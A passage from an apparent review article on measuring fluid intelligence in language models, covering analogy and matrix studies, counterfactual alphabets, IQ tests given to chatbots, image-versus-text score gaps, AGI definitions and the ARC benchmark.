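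Researchers can also intervene on a model in ways that are impossible with people, by changing its training data, weights or prompt and observing the effect on many tests at once. Sühr and colleagues adopt Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. If a change raised scores on matrices, number series and verbal analogies but not vocabulary, that would support reading the matrix score as a measure of Gf. If only the matrix score rose, the change would probably have taught the model something about matrices.

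## Text matrices and letter-string analogies given to language models

Researchers first gave matrix problems to large language models as text, since the models could not process pictures. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on a text version of Raven's test and three kinds of analogy. GPT-3 matched or outperformed the students on most of the problems. The paper concluded that GPT-3 had acquired the ability to reason by analogy without any training on the task. Critics replied that GPT-3 might have learned from similar problems in its training data, and both sides then altered the problems to test this.

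### Matrices made of digits

Webb and colleagues wrote digit matrices, in which each cell contains one or more digits instead of shapes. This is one of their problems:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 7 1 | 8 9 | 6 3 |
| Row 2 | 6 9 | 7 3 | 5 1 |
| Row 3 | 5 3 | 6 1 | ? |

The left digit goes down by one with each row, so the left digits in the third column are 6, 5 and 4. The right digits in each row are 1, 3 and 9 in some order. The last row is missing the 9, so the answer is 4 9.

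The problems combined up to three such rules. A separate set used a single logical rule, for instance that the third cell contains every digit in the first two. Forty students each solved 32 kinds of problem, first writing an answer and then choosing one from eight options. GPT-3 received 40 versions of each kind, without the instructions and worked example that the students had.

GPT-3 scored above the students' average on every type of problem, although some students beat it and one made no mistakes. When both had to produce an answer, GPT-3's odds of success (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.88 times the students' odds. If the students had solved 60 per cent of the problems, that ratio would put GPT-3 at about 74 per cent. With answer options the ratio was 6.27, but this comparison is less fair because the students picked an option, while the researchers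 calculated how probable each option was as a continuation of GPT-3's text and counted the most probable one as its choice.

The students' error rates on the digit version were close to those of another group on Raven's original figures, so the two versions seem to be similar tests for people, but they may not be for a language model.

### Letter strings, words and stories

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a small, controlled setting for studying how people make analogies. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, how should *i j k l* change? Most people replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer *i j k m*. The problem gets harder when the second string has a different form. For *i i j j k k l l*, the solver must treat each pair as a unit to get *i i j j k k m m*. For *cold cool warm*, the answer is *cold cool hot*.

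Webb and colleagues used six kinds of change in their letter-string analogies: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter that breaks the sequence, and sorting. GPT-3's odds of success were 1.76 times those of 57 students. GPT-3 also matched or beat people on most sets of verbal analogies of the form "hot is to cold as tall is to what?"

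The students did clearly better than GPT-3 on stories. They read one story and then chose which of two others had the same pattern of cause and effect. When the matching story was about different characters and events, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than chance. GPT-4 did better in a first trial, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) found that its answers depended partly on the order of the two choices. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 13 when it came second. People were right 78 per cent of the time in either order.

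### What a shared pattern of difficulty shows

Webb and colleagues also compared which problems were hard for GPT-3 and for people. GPT-3's scores correlated with the students' at 0.39 across 32 kinds of digit matrix and at 0.70 across 41 kinds of letter-string problem. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse on matrices that had more rules or included a progression. Webb and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 might have developed mechanisms similar to those behind human analogical reasoning, but allowed that its intelligence could be fundamentally different.

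The effects went in the same direction for the students and GPT-3 but differed greatly in size. Logic problems were harder when the matching digits were in different positions from cell to cell, which multiplied the students' odds of success by 0.52 and GPT-3's by 0.06. A solver who got 80 per cent of the aligned problems right would get 68 per cent of the misaligned ones right if affected as much as the students, and 19 per cent if affected as much as GPT-3.

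Models and people can also find the same problems hard for other reasons. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, pointed out that people write down fewer solutions to problems they find hard, so a model trained on their text would have fewer examples to learn from. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, found that a model can show a human-like pattern of difficulty even when it scores poorly. They gave 25 people and eight models sequences of items arranged in eight patterns, such as ABCDDCBA. Microsoft's Phi-4 got only 32 per cent right, where guessing would give 25 per cent, yet its scores across the patterns correlated with people's at 0.78. Llama-3.3-70B was far more accurate, but its correlation was only 0.42.

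In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that matching human behaviour does not identify the mechanism behind it, with the digit matrices as their main example. To find out what the match depends on, they recommend comparing several models or altered versions of one model, whereas the critics of the GPT-3 study changed the problems.

### Changing the alphabet

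Hodel and West noted that many web pages discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3 could have seen relatives of the test items in training (contamination). They therefore shuffled the alphabet and told GPT-3 to use this one:

*xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse*

Suppose *b f z t* changes to *b f z n*, and the solver has to change *p d i c* in the same way. In the shuffled alphabet, *n* comes straight after *t*, so the change again replaces the last letter with its successor. The letter after *c* is *s*, so the answer is *p d i s*. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would write *p d i d*.

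*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term "counterfactual task" for a familiar task with one convention changed, such as arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well on the changed task as on the usual one.

Hodel and West also made some problems harder by using steps of two letters instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems in four of the six categories. It stayed near its earlier level only when it had to sort letters or remove a repeated one, where the problem already contains every letter of the answer. But 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on the changed problems as they had on the original ones. Before the human results came in, the GPT-3 study's first author had expected the changes to make the problems much harder for people too.

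Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 got 49, and GPT-4 got 45. People's scores hardly changed as the alphabet became stranger, while the models' scores dropped. People's lead was much smaller when the second string also had a different form. With one such complication, people scored 36 per cent and GPT-3 scored 33.

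*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tested 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on similar problems in Latin letters, Greek letters and invented symbols. According to Lewis and Mitchell, the models did worse than people on the unfamiliar versions.

Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit matrices. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on scores. Moving the blank from the last cell to a random one left people at about the same level (77 per cent, against 72 on the original problems), but GPT-4 fell from 81 per cent to 48, even though it could identify the blank's position and the rules had not changed. This is probably because a model can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. The result is stronger evidence against a general grasp of the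 rules than the alphabet results, because the solver does not have to learn a new sequence. It applies only to answers given without written working, since Lewis and Mitchell asked for the answer alone.

### Counting and code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver must work out the position of each letter in an unfamiliar list. Language models of the time were bad at counting. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right 10.8 per cent of the time.

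Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) then gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. Their preprint includes one of its solutions, to the problem of changing *k w b f* in the same way that *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters and got positions 12, 13, 14, 15 for *q a h v* and 12, 13, 14, 17 for *q a h m*. It concluded that the last letter moves forward two places. It then used code to move *f* from position 6 to position 8, which is *t*, and produced the correct answer, *k w b t*.

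When GPT-4 could run code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 196 people recruited online. Without code, its accuracy was 21.7 per cent. The version that could run code scored 22.5 per cent when told not to use it, so hidden instructions in that version cannot explain the improvement. Without code, GPT-4 did slightly better when it could write out its reasoning, but it still scored well below people. The training data for this GPT-4 could have included Hodel and West's published problems, but with code it did just as well on a newly shuffled alphabet.

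This is good evidence that running code caused the improvement, but it does not show that counting was the only thing the code supplied. In the printed solution, code also applied the rule and put the answer together. The preprint's error counts show that the benefit depended on the type of problem, with 20 problems of each type:

| Type of problem | GPT-4 with code, correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
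| Successor | 19 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 |
| Predecessor | 16 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 |
| Sort | 6 |
| Correct the sequence | 0 |

All nine errors in extending a sequence were on problems with steps of two, where GPT-4 did not use code to measure the step and assumed it was one. This supports the counting explanation. The failures in the last two rows are harder to attribute to counting, although 22 of the 34 errors there followed a different rule that also fitted the example. For example, if *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, the intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. In the published analysis, 38 per cent of all GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

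Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that the problems require counting. A solver can find the letter after *b* in a reordered alphabet without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. In their check, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, even in reordered alphabets. But a solver must also notice, without being asked, that *n* comes right after *t*. GPT-4 measured distances between letters poorly, which suggests that this step was difficult for it. Neither experiment tests the step by itself.

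The two sides also disagree about what should count as solving the problem. Lewis and Mitchell argue that turning letters into numbers defeats the purpose of a test that its inventors meant to be free of arithmetic. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did this without being told to. Their reply is reasonable if fluid intelligence means any capacity to solve new problems. It is weaker as a defense of comparing GPT-4 with people, because GPT-4 used a programming tool and the people had none.

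### The shuffled alphabet in 2026

The best recent models no longer fail on these problems. Long, Xu and Parhi (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, 2026) gave five models the problems from the 2025 reply, 600 with steps of one and 600 with steps of two. They do not mention giving the models a code tool.

| Model | Steps of one (% correct) | Steps of two (% correct) |
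|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in the 2025 study got 51.5 per cent of the two-step problems right, and four of the five models now score higher. GPT-5.4 also solved 98 per cent of the one-step problems that involve correcting a sequence, a type GPT-4 had failed at even with code. But Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3 per cent of the two-step versions of these problems, and GLM-5.3 only 7 per cent.

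GPT-5.4 scored 89.3 per cent on the one-step problems at low reasoning effort, about ten points less than at high effort. This fits the idea that earlier models lacked a reliable way to work through the alphabet, but it fits equally well with GPT-5.4 being better at finding the rule. All 1,200 problems use a single alphabet that Hodel and West published in 2023, so the newer models may have trained on it. Using a new alphabet for each problem would remove that doubt.

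### Longer rows, larger numbers and noise

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original digit matrices, or the version with a moved blank, on models from late 2025 or 2026. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the digit matrices with an older open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the original effects. Other researchers have switched to generating matrices with a program, which can produce unlimited new items and vary one feature at a time.

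In RAVEN, an early generated set of this kind, each wrong option differed from the right answer in one attribute. A solver could therefore ignore the matrix and pick the option that had the most in common with the others. A corrected set, I-RAVEN, removed this shortcut. Its text version uses three numbers to represent the shape, size and colour of the figure in each cell.

*I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the rows from 3 cells to 10 and let each number take up to 1,000 values instead of 10. One rule is arithmetic, so the last number in a long row may be the sum of the nine before it. The paper compared two ordinary language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, with two reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

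| Model | 3 cells, 10 values (% correct) | 10 cells, 100 values (% correct) | 10 cells, 1,000 values (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 79.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.0 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 86.6 | 77.6 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 |

The first two columns differ in both row length and range, so either could explain the drop between them. The second and third columns differ only in range, which had little effect. The researchers also gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 more help by asking about each attribute separately and taking the most common of seven answers.

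These totals hide a failure on the arithmetic rule. GPT-4 got 73.6 per cent of the arithmetic values right in the short rows and 8.4 per cent in the long rows with the widest range. Its total stayed high because many problems contain no arithmetic. Two of the three attributes can follow the arithmetic rule, each with a probability of one in four, and the options in the printed examples offer only two values for each attribute. A solver who knew every other rule but guessed at arithmetic would therefore get each of these two attributes right with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8, and both right with probability (7/8)², or 77 per cent, which is almost exactly GPT-4's score.

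On the same long rows, o3-mini got 60.8 per cent of the arithmetic values right and DeepSeek R1 got 65.8. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are much better at arithmetic rules. These models probably are better, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because they chose from the options, where a guess is right half the time, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 apparently had to produce the values themselves. On the totals, which give a fairer comparison, the reasoning models lead GPT-4 by only four to six points.

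The researchers then added two kinds of noise to the long rows. When each cell also contained ten random numbers, o3-mini's score fell from 81.0 to 69.8 per cent and DeepSeek R1's from 82.8 to 77.0. In another version, each number was replaced by three candidates with probabilities, such as 852 at 12 per cent, 853 at 74 and 854 at 14. This lowered o3-mini's score to 75.6 per cent and DeepSeek R1's to 63.0. With both kinds of noise, they scored 17.0 and 23.2 per cent, not far above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

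The true value was always the most probable candidate, so a solver could have recovered the original numbers by ignoring the other two. The models did not do this reliably. But no people took these versions, and most would probably struggle to add nine three-digit numbers or search thirteen columns of figures for a pattern. The results show where these two models fail, but not that people reason better under the same conditions.

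Haznitrama and colleagues compared people with somewhat newer models on 200 generated matrices made of characters and strings. GPT-5 got 54 per cent right when choosing from eight options and 60.5 per cent when writing its own answer. In the same two formats, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 69 and 55.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56 and 38.5 per cent. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning for Grok and Claude because it used up their permitted output before they answered. In some written answers, models found the right rule for each attribute but produced a string that broke the overall pattern.

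People averaged 43 per cent with options and 44 per cent without, but only nine people took each version. Their scores varied so much that the true average with options could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 56 per cent. Of the three models, only Grok 4 Fast scored clearly above that range.

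## Whole intelligence tests given to language models

Psychologists usually measure someone's intelligence with a battery of different tests. They compare each score with those of a representative sample of people and combine the results into an IQ. Researchers and hobbyists now do the same with language models. Anyone can calculate an IQ from a model's answers, but much of what psychologists conclude from a person's IQ depends on research with people and may not hold for a model.

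### Adapting a clinical test

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A psychologist normally administers this test in person. Newer models have replaced all ten, but the study shows what adapting such a test involves.

The battery has four parts, each with its own index on the IQ scale. In the verbal comprehension tests, people define words, answer general knowledge questions and explain how two things are alike, such as a kite and an aeroplane. In the working memory tests, they repeat strings of digits and do mental arithmetic. The researchers turned both sets of tests into written prompts. The perceptual reasoning tests use pictures, so only the six models that could process images took them. These tests include matrix problems,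 visual puzzles (choosing pieces that fit together to make a picture) and figure weights (choosing shapes to balance a scale).

A language model can't arrange blocks by hand, as one perceptual test requires, so the researchers used the figure weights test instead. They left out the processing speed tests, in which people copy or search for symbols under a time limit, because they saw no way to keep close enough to the standard procedure for the human norms to apply. A full-scale IQ requires all four indexes, including processing speed, so no model received one.

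Other tests changed when they were adapted for language models. When told to listen, some models replied that they could not hear. On the digit test, a person hears each digit once and has to remember it, whereas a model still has the whole string in its prompt when it answers. All ten models reached the 99.6th percentile at repeating digits in order, even Gemini Nano, a small model meant to run on a device rather than in a data centre. This is weak evidence of a good working memory, since the models only had to copy the digits.

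Clinical psychologists marked the answers and converted them using the norms for people aged 25 to 29. On each subtest, people of that age average 10, with a standard deviation of 3. These are some of the results:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension index | 141 | 145 | 89 |
| Similarities | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Vocabulary | 16 | 19 | 4 |
| General knowledge | 19 | 19 | 19 |
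| Working memory index | 150 | 145 | 95 |
| Perceptual reasoning index | 58 | 81 | Not given |
| Matrix problems | 1 | 8 | Not given |
| Visual puzzles | 2 | 2 | Not given |
| Figure weights | 6 | 10 | Not given |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest perceptual reasoning index, at the 10th percentile. The other five models scored between 50 and 58, lower than at least 99.7 per cent of people. All five got the minimum score of 1 on matrix problems, the subtest closest to the usual measure of fluid intelligence (Gf).

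### What an IQ of 130 means

Suppose a test has 35 problems, and adults solve 20 of them on average with a standard deviation of 5. Someone who solves 30 is two standard deviations above the average:

(30 − 20) / 5 = 2

IQ = 100 + 15 × 2 = 130

About 2.3 per cent of adults score higher. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš and Gams, 2025) uses the same formula to put models on the human scale.

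Psychologists can conclude more than this about a person, because they know how reliable people's scores are and how scores on different tests correlate. If the test has a reliability of 0.90, a person who scores 130 probably had some good luck, and the best estimate of their long-run average is 127, with a 95 per cent range from about 118 to 136. If scores on the test correlate at 0.6 with scores on a vocabulary test, the person will probably do well on vocabulary too, with an expected score of 118 (100 + 0.6 × 30).

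A model that solves 30 problems outscores about 98 per cent of adults. But the test's reliability and its correlation with vocabulary were measured in people, so they don't support the same predictions about a model. The score also doesn't show that the model has as much reasoning ability as a person with an IQ of 130, unless the test has measurement invariance between people and models.

A verbal comprehension index can be very misleading when it describes a language model. A person with an index of 89 is usually a little below average on each of the tests behind it. Gemini Nano also had an index of 89, but its score on general knowledge was one of the highest possible, and 99.9 per cent of people would beat its score on similarities.

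GPT-4o's verbal index was 83 points above its perceptual one. If the two indexes correlate at 0.6 in people, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.6), or 13.4 points. GPT-4o's difference is more than six times as large, which would occur in fewer than one person in a billion if the scores followed a normal distribution. Its two indexes average about 100, the same as an ordinary person's, although each is far from 100.

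The choice of norms also affects the result, because IQ norms depend on age and a model has no comparable age. If Galatzer-Levy and colleagues had used the norms for people in their seventies, the same answers would have produced higher perceptual scores.

Very high IQ scores are uncertain even for people. Only about one person in 740 scores above 145, so a reference group of 1,000 would typically include one or two such people. The difference between a score of 145 and one of 150 depends mostly on how the test's publisher extends the scale beyond the people it has tested.

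### Verbal, numerical and visual questions

Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, an IQ test with 14 types of question (*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, 2025). Petrova describes it as a self-scoring test first published in 1996 (*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, 2026). The smallest models, with about 7 billion parameters, had estimated IQs between 89 and 110, and the largest had estimated IQs between 111 and 131.

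The models did best on verbal questions. GPT-4 answered 79 per cent of these correctly, but 53 per cent of the numerical ones. No model got more than 20 per cent of the missing-number problems right, which people solve by working out an unstated rule. The best models scored about 125 on questions in text and 103 on visual questions. Every model failed every item on counting shapes hidden in a larger figure.

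An estimated visual IQ of 103 is far above the 50 to 58 that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found for most models of roughly the same generation. The two studies used different visual tests and norms, so whether these models seemed average or severely impaired depended largely on the test.

Scores also depended on the instructions. Microsoft's Bing Chat had three modes that used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode had an estimated IQ of up to 132 and did especially well on analogies. The precise mode scored slightly lower overall but did better on strict logic, and the balanced mode did worst. In another trial, one model criticised another's answers, and the model being criticised then answered again. Small models improved after criticism from a large model, but large models got worse when the critic was small, because bad criticism led them to change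 correct answers.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) makes the most sweeping argument against such tests. It reports tests of models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. Each answer was marked twice, once for matching the expected text exactly and once by another model acting as judge. On knowledge questions, every model matched the expected text 100 per cent of the time, but the judge accepted only 25 to 62 per cent of the answers. Reddy concludes that human theories of ability are fundamentally incompatible with language models.

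Faulty scoring is a much better explanation. Under the printed instructions, the judge gives 1.0 for a correct answer and also 1.0 for an incorrect one. In the paper's example of a knowledge question, the answer "The capital of France is Paris" followed by further detail gets no exact-match credit, which is hard to reconcile with perfect exact-match scores for every model. The reported IQs are also inconsistent with the judge's scores. GPT-5 averaged 0.76 across the four abilities and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.62, but GPT-5's reported IQ was 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 121. A second method of calculation gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of 81. These results are no evidence for or against using CHC theory with models.

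### Public and unpublished tests

The IQs in news reports about language models mostly come from TrackingAI, a website that gives chatbots an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. The test is public, so the models' training data may include the questions and discussions of the answers. When OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 questions right, Maxim Lott of TrackingAI wrote new questions and kept them offline. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 still had a large lead over other models on the new questions.

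Later models have also done better on the public test than on the unpublished one. The first and last rows below come from Jaš and Gams, and the middle row from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*.

| | Public test | Unpublished test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, May 2024 | About 80 | About 70 |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 136 | 116 |
| Best model, September 2025 | About 140 | About 125 |

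Jaš and Gams suggest that contamination explains why scores are higher on the public test and have risen faster there. It could easily account for some of the gap between the two tests, but the gap would also appear if the unpublished questions were harder or if TrackingAI converted scores on them to IQs more strictly. Contamination with the public questions cannot explain most of the progress, because the best score rose by about 55 points on the unpublished test and 60 on the public one, but training on many similar puzzles could raise both scores.

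Scores have continued to rise. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 on the public test in 2026. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) reports mid-May estimates from another site, AI IQ: about 136 for GPT-5.5, 132 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and 131 for both GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 are different versions, but the 19-point gap between them is large enough to suggest that the two sites' scales do not match.

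Jaš and Gams extended the trend in a straight line and projected an IQ of about 170 on the public test by September 2026. By their figures, only about one person in 670,000 would score higher. A test with 35 questions cannot support such a claim, because everyone who answers all of them correctly gets the same score, and no ordinary reference group is large enough to show how rare that score is.

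### Seeing and reasoning

Low scores on picture tests could mean that a model reasons badly or that it misreads the pictures. TrackingAI provides a simple comparison, because it gives some models the Mensa test both in words and as images. The blog Mr Branding (2025) lists these scores from June 2025:

| | In words | As images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 133 | 86 | 47 |
| Gemini Pro | 124 | 96 | 28 |
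| Claude 4 Opus | 118 | 80 | 38 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 118 | 97 | 21 |
| Grok 3 Think | 111 | 62 | 49 |
| OpenAI o1-pro | 102 | 79 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 63 | 28 |

All seven models did worse with images, by an average of 33 points. Individual scores are imprecise. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), which drew on the same site about a week earlier, gives Claude 4 Sonnet 127 rather than 118. But the drop with images is unlikely to be chance, because it is large and appears in all seven models.

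The gap had almost closed by April 2026 for at least one model. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports a score of 145 for the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro, five points below the 150 that CryptoSlate reported for GPT-5.4 Pro. Better vision is the obvious explanation, though familiarity with a public test could also have helped.

The difference between the two versions should not be attributed entirely to vision, because the version in words may also require less reasoning. Someone who describes a matrix in words has already decided which features matter and which parts to give the same name. Carpenter and colleagues found that some of the hardest items in Raven's test are hard because people pair the wrong parts of neighbouring cells, a difficulty that a good description can remove.

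Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three kinds of test in both text and image form. The models generally did better with text on all three. On matrix problems, people did better with images, averaging 81 per cent on the image items in an earlier study and about 44 per cent on the text items. The image and text matrices were different problems, so the scores cannot show exactly how much the format mattered. But the models probably didn't do better with text just because the text problems were easier, since people found those problems harder.

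A memory game allowed a closer comparison. A token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes until it turns up. It then moves to a box that has not held it before, and the game continues until every box has held it once. A good player does not reopen a box that is known to be empty. The score is

share of tokens found × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

The models could refer to all their earlier moves, so they did not have to remember them. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 with an added text description that contained no new information about the game. For the 11 people who played, it made no significant difference whether the game was shown in images or text.

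Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble manipulating information they already have. But trouble reading the images would explain GPT-5's improvement with text at least as well, since the text described the same situation. Their error analysis does not rule this out. They classify reopening an empty box as a failure to keep track of the game, but a model that misread which boxes it had opened would make the same mistake. Weaker models also made more errors that were clearly not about strategy, such as choosing a box that did not exist.

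In their written reasoning on matrices, some models described features that were not in the picture, while others overlooked a simple rule and proposed something more elaborate, such as a "symmetry grid". Hints about the kinds of pattern to look for had no significant average effect with either images or text. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness is in abstract reasoning. With images, though, a hint would also not help much if the model had misread the figures.

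These comparisons suggest that models up to 2025 scored low on figural tests largely because they had trouble reading images, and partly because they made reasoning errors. The models tested by Abdelkarim and colleagues also did badly at finding missing numbers in numerical puzzles, which also points to reasoning errors.

### Definitions of AGI based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities worth 10 points each, so an AGI would score 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got the full 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 0 for storing new long-term memories.

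The ability they call on-the-spot reasoning is close to fluid intelligence. GPT-4 got 0 out of 10 for it and GPT-5 got 7.

| Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Main test and standard | GPT-5's points |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 86 per cent on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | Percentile on two private sets of Raven-type matrices | 2 of 4 |
| Theory of mind | Human-level scores on two sets of questions about what people know or believe | 2 of 2 |
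| Planning | 90 per cent on two sets of planning problems | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptation | Fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test whose hidden rule changes | 0 of 1 |

Induction is the part closest to the usual tests of Gf. Hendrycks and colleagues present the matrices both in words and as pictures. On each version, a model gets 1 point for an average percentile of at least 50 and 2 points for at least 90. GPT-5's total of 2 points could mean that it beat 90 per cent of people in words and fewer than half in pictures, or that it got 1 point on each version. The paper does not report which. The first possibility would fit the difference that TrackingAI found in other models. It would also fit GPT-5's score of zero for visual reasoning, which counts as a separate ability.

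The other 5 points depend on published question sets, so contamination is a greater risk there. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones to check for memorised answers. The card-sorting result also needs care, because of the tests Haznitrama and colleagues gave GPT-5 and other models, the models came closest to people on a similar one. That version gave the models a full record of earlier moves and was scored differently.

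The AGI score and an IQ can give very different impressions of the same ability. GPT-4 Turbo had a working memory index of 150 on the Wechsler scale, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 2 of 10 points for working memory. Both models got roughly full marks for text, but the AGI definition also covers sounds, images and video, which the Wechsler index leaves out.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that tests of fluid reasoning predict people's results on other tests but may not do so for AI. They therefore weight all ten abilities equally and describe the Raven-type matrices as a measure of abstract induction rather than of a model's overall intelligence. Their approach still assumes that the abilities CHC theory identifies from differences between people are the right ones to add up for a machine.

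Adding up the ten scores also lets a strength compensate for a weakness, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model could score 90 overall and still be unable to store new memories, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Multiplying GPT-5's scores together and taking the tenth root, instead of adding them, would give a total of 0, because one of the ten is 0.

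*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework of ten faculties without a single total score: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. The list draws on psychology and neuroscience more broadly than CHC theory does. Fluid intelligence falls under several of these faculties. For instance, reasoning includes drawing valid conclusions, and executive functions include planning and switching between rules.

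One proposal is to give AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. An independent group would check the tasks and results. Each system would then get a profile showing the percentage of people it beats on each faculty, with an estimate of the uncertainty. This would be much better evidence than a leaderboard IQ because the people and the system would have taken the same test, but it would not by itself establish measurement invariance.

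Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and accept that this is like crediting a person with more intelligence for having a calculator. They also set aside how a system reaches its answers, so their profiles could not show whether it solves problems the way people do.

The profiles they present are of hypothetical systems. Nobody appears to have published a real model's profile using their method, or an AGI score for any model newer than GPT-5 using Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

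## ARC, a fluid-reasoning test meant for people and machines

Most of the tests in the previous sections began as tests for people, and researchers later adapted them for language models. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) for both people and machines from the start. In each ARC puzzle, the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Chollet intended the puzzles to measure a human-like form of fluid intelligence, and the best language models now solve nearly all of them. Whether this shows that the models have fluid intelligence depends on how well ARC measures it in people and on what the tested systems consisted of.

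### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet separates intelligence from skill. People have to learn chess, so someone who plays it well has shown some ability to learn other difficult things. A chess program may play well because of what its programmers built in or because it trained on millions of games, so its skill is no evidence that it could learn anything else. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system almost any level of skill. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

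His formula gives the system a value for each task. In simplified form, the value is

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system performs once it has learned the task. Priors are how much of the solution it has before it starts, and experience is how much relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the solution has to go beyond what worked in training. A system's intelligence is its average value over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

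A task has a generalization difficulty of zero if the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works in the test. Chollet illustrates a harder case with points on a line. A learner is told that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

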